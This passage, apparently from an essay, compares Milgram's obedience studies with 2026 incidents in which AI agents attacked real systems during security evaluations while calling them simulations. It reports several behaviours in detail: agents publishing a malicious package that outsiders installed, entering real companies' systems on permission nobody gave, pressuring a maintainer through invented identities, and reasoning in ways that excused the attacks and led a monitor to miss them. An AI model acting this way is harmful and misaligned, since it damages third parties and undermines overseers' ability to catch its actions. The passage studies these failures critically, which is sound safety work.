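| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
| Another volunteer gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |

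Obedience fell by more than half between the first row and the fourth, where participants had to touch the victim. A virtual-reality study comes even closer to a language model's position. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater, Antley and colleagues had people give shocks to a computer-generated woman they all knew was not real. Six of the 23 who could see and hear her stopped early. All 11 who received her answers only as text gave every shock.

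The groups were so small that the difference in how many people stopped could be chance, but 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. The text group also never received a protest. Some of them might have stopped if the woman had typed that she was in pain and wanted to leave, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of text from the effect of receiving no objection.

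The reply has some merit. Direct contact with a victim gives people an immediate, felt reason to stop, and a system without a body may need some substitute. But contact seems mainly to strengthen people's aversion to causing harm. People in the next room already knew that a strong shock hurts, so moving them closer taught them little. Even the sympathy that contact brings depends on a person's role. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, a brain-imaging study, found that people's neural response to another's pain was weaker when they had little power over what happened, and weaker still when they didn't carry out the act themselves.

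Seeing others refuse also restrained Milgram's participants more than physical contact with the victim did. Twelve people continued to the end while holding the victim's hand to the plate. Only four continued to the end when two other volunteers refused to go on, although watching someone refuse gave them no new information about how much a shock hurts.

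## Agents told that real computer systems were a simulation

Some of Milgram's participants may have kept giving shocks because they doubted the shocks hurt anyone. In 2026, several AI agents, which are language models that can use software over many steps, did real damage while treating the systems they attacked as part of an exercise. On 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests.

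### A false statement in the prompt

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a piece of secret information. Anthropic's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the internet connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

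The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | How it described the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | It stopped the attack |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
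| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget of tokens |

Other companies had similar cases. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let its Muse Spark model onto the internet, where the model exploited a weakness in another company's system, according to a news report quoted by software developer Willison (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like those in the earlier incidents. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google among the companies that have disclosed misbehaviour by their agents.

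In July Anthropic thought the models had mostly been unable to tell that the systems were real. It wrote that they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September in a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thinks the models disregarded or misread evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were reckless about possible harm.

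### Checking a claim from inside the input

The first reading is worth considering because a language model receives everything as input, including the instruction that there is no internet, a document found during the exercise and a reply from a remote computer. A model can check one part of its input by comparing it with other parts or by taking an action, but the result of that action is also input. This is a problem of epistemic grounding, since the model needs reliable information to check the claim that there is no internet.

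Tools do add something that a base model lacks. The octopus on the telegraph cable could only listen until it cut the line, but an agent can send a request to a computer and get a reply that depends on the state of that computer. The reply is a live causal link to the world. However, the designers of a realistic exercise try to make its replies look the same. Bayes' rule describes how much a reply should change a model's mind:

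odds of real after the reply = odds before × P(reply | real) / P(reply | simulated)

Suppose the prompt puts the odds that the internet is real at 1 to 99. A reply that is ten times as likely if the internet is real as if it is simulated raises those odds to 10 to 99, so a simulation is still much more likely. Three such replies, if independent, raise them to 1,000 to 99. The prompt was therefore a good reason to be sceptical at first, but not for hours.

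A model can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the simulation is perfect. Every reply is then equally likely whether the systems are real or simulated, so no amount of evidence changes the odds. The internal research model ended up with roughly this view. After its assigned target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a sealed replica. It should have given that idea a very low probability from the start, because copying the internet for a single exercise would be extremely expensive.

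An action that shows whether a system is real can also cause harm. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The installations were strong evidence that the library was real, but that evidence came too late to protect anyone, and the model took the systems for scripted actors in the exercise.

### How Mythos 5 treated the evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model clearly treated its latest result as a sign that it was on the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

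That comparison exaggerates the bias. The copies saw no earlier context, so they presumably hadn't read that there was no internet access, and they were asked directly whether the result was real. A sensible person told to expect a realistic exercise would also judge more of the results to be simulated. But the model's view also changed in a way that the prompt doesn't account for. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. About 170 actions later the figure was around 15%, although the model had seen more signs by then that it was on the real internet.

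The model also lowered its estimate when someone pointed out what the estimate implied. In one follow-up conversation, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. Someone then asked why it was going ahead when it had written that it wouldn't take the step against a real target. The model called the figure "a lazy hedge" and reduced it to at most 1 or 2%.

A model can have good reason to stop without being sure that its target is real. If there is a 5% chance that it is, stopping is better whenever the harm to a real victim would be more than 19 times as bad as failing the exercise (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). Breaking into a stranger's computer is surely worse than that. Lowering the estimate to 1% raises the threshold to 99 and makes continuing easier to justify, but the model had learned nothing new about its target.

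Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcript with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88% of replays with signs of a real system, compared with about 11% without them. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays in both cases. This suggests that failure to recognise the evidence wasn't the only reason it went ahead.

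Blunt statements worked better. When Mythos 5 was told, in one added line, that the host was live on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to put it. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40% when placed three turns earlier. The model evidently had some tendency to stay within bounds, but its own recent activity could override that tendency.

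Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates this activity into sentences. In 19% of the actions where the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tool's output described the surroundings as real. This output can contain fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result only as a weak hint. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest, and no attempt by the model to hide what it had done.

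### Real targets and assumed permission

The other models don't fit either reading neatly. Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because its name matched the target's and its website was reachable. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model acknowledged every time that nobody had.

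In replays, better evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (67% of the time, compared with 69% without that evidence). A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, mostly for actions that only read information, and a note from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero. A reply from a computer can show that it exists, but rarely shows whether its owner has agreed to an attack, and the model didn't check.

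The internal research model was more careful and stopped without prompting when it recognised a real company. Anthropic first took this as a sign that newer models behave better, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when the instructions said that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its impossible task eight times, but the abort command didn't work. So the exercises were part of the problem, because they gave models a goal they couldn't reach and no way to stop.

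The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July. The false claim about internet access played no part in it, because the institute had deliberately allowed access. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The model had at first ruled out an approach because of the real harm it would cause. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model later wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on.

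*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute reran the incident with simulated replies. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary to say in up to 16 ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

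Five of the six other models the researchers compared also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. These models could recognise harm without avoiding it, as could Claude's base model, which ranked fraud about level with being interrupted. But when the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between the models' answers and behaviour in just three models.

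Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's conduct "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument about the maintainer, such as inferring from a file of instructions for AI assistants that the maintainer was an AI too. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the task to continue. If Mythos 5 had simply been confused, some of its errors should have suggested that the maintainer was real. A lack of ability is also an unlikely cause, because Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable models from the same company did.

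For Mythos 5, then, the evidence supports the second reading much better than the first. However, the replays really were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right. That doesn't excuse the original attacks, but it makes the rates in the replays less certain.

### Training after pretraining

All these models had much more training after next-token prediction, including long reinforcement learning on tasks with tools, so their behavior is only indirect evidence of what prediction alone produces. Some of the likely causes lie in this later training, where many of the tasks were simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, Anthropic found the model excusing reckless or dishonest acts because a website or program was simulated, which was true in those episodes. Anthropic suspects that training on simulated tasks makes its models too ready to assume a simulation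 when they are unsure, though it found no single root cause.

A comparison between two versions of Mythos 5 is more informative. Anthropic trained the released version without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It later trained a copy from midway through reinforcement learning on a wider set of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. Pretraining can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both.

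Newer models also did better. In the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. That suspicion may partly explain their better results.

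The statement about the internet was an honest error from a source the agents had good reason to trust, so believing it at first wasn't a sign of manipulability. Mythos 5's later failing was almost the reverse of what step 5 describes. It had good reasons to change course and didn't, whereas the models in the persuasion experiments changed their positions without a good reason. Still, someone who wanted an agent to attack a real company could tell it the same falsehood on purpose, and the model's own reasoning might then lead it to carry out the attack.

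That reasoning did mislead another model. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor based on Opus 4.8, which checks for dangerous actions after they happen. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the messages, the actions and their results, it flagged about half.
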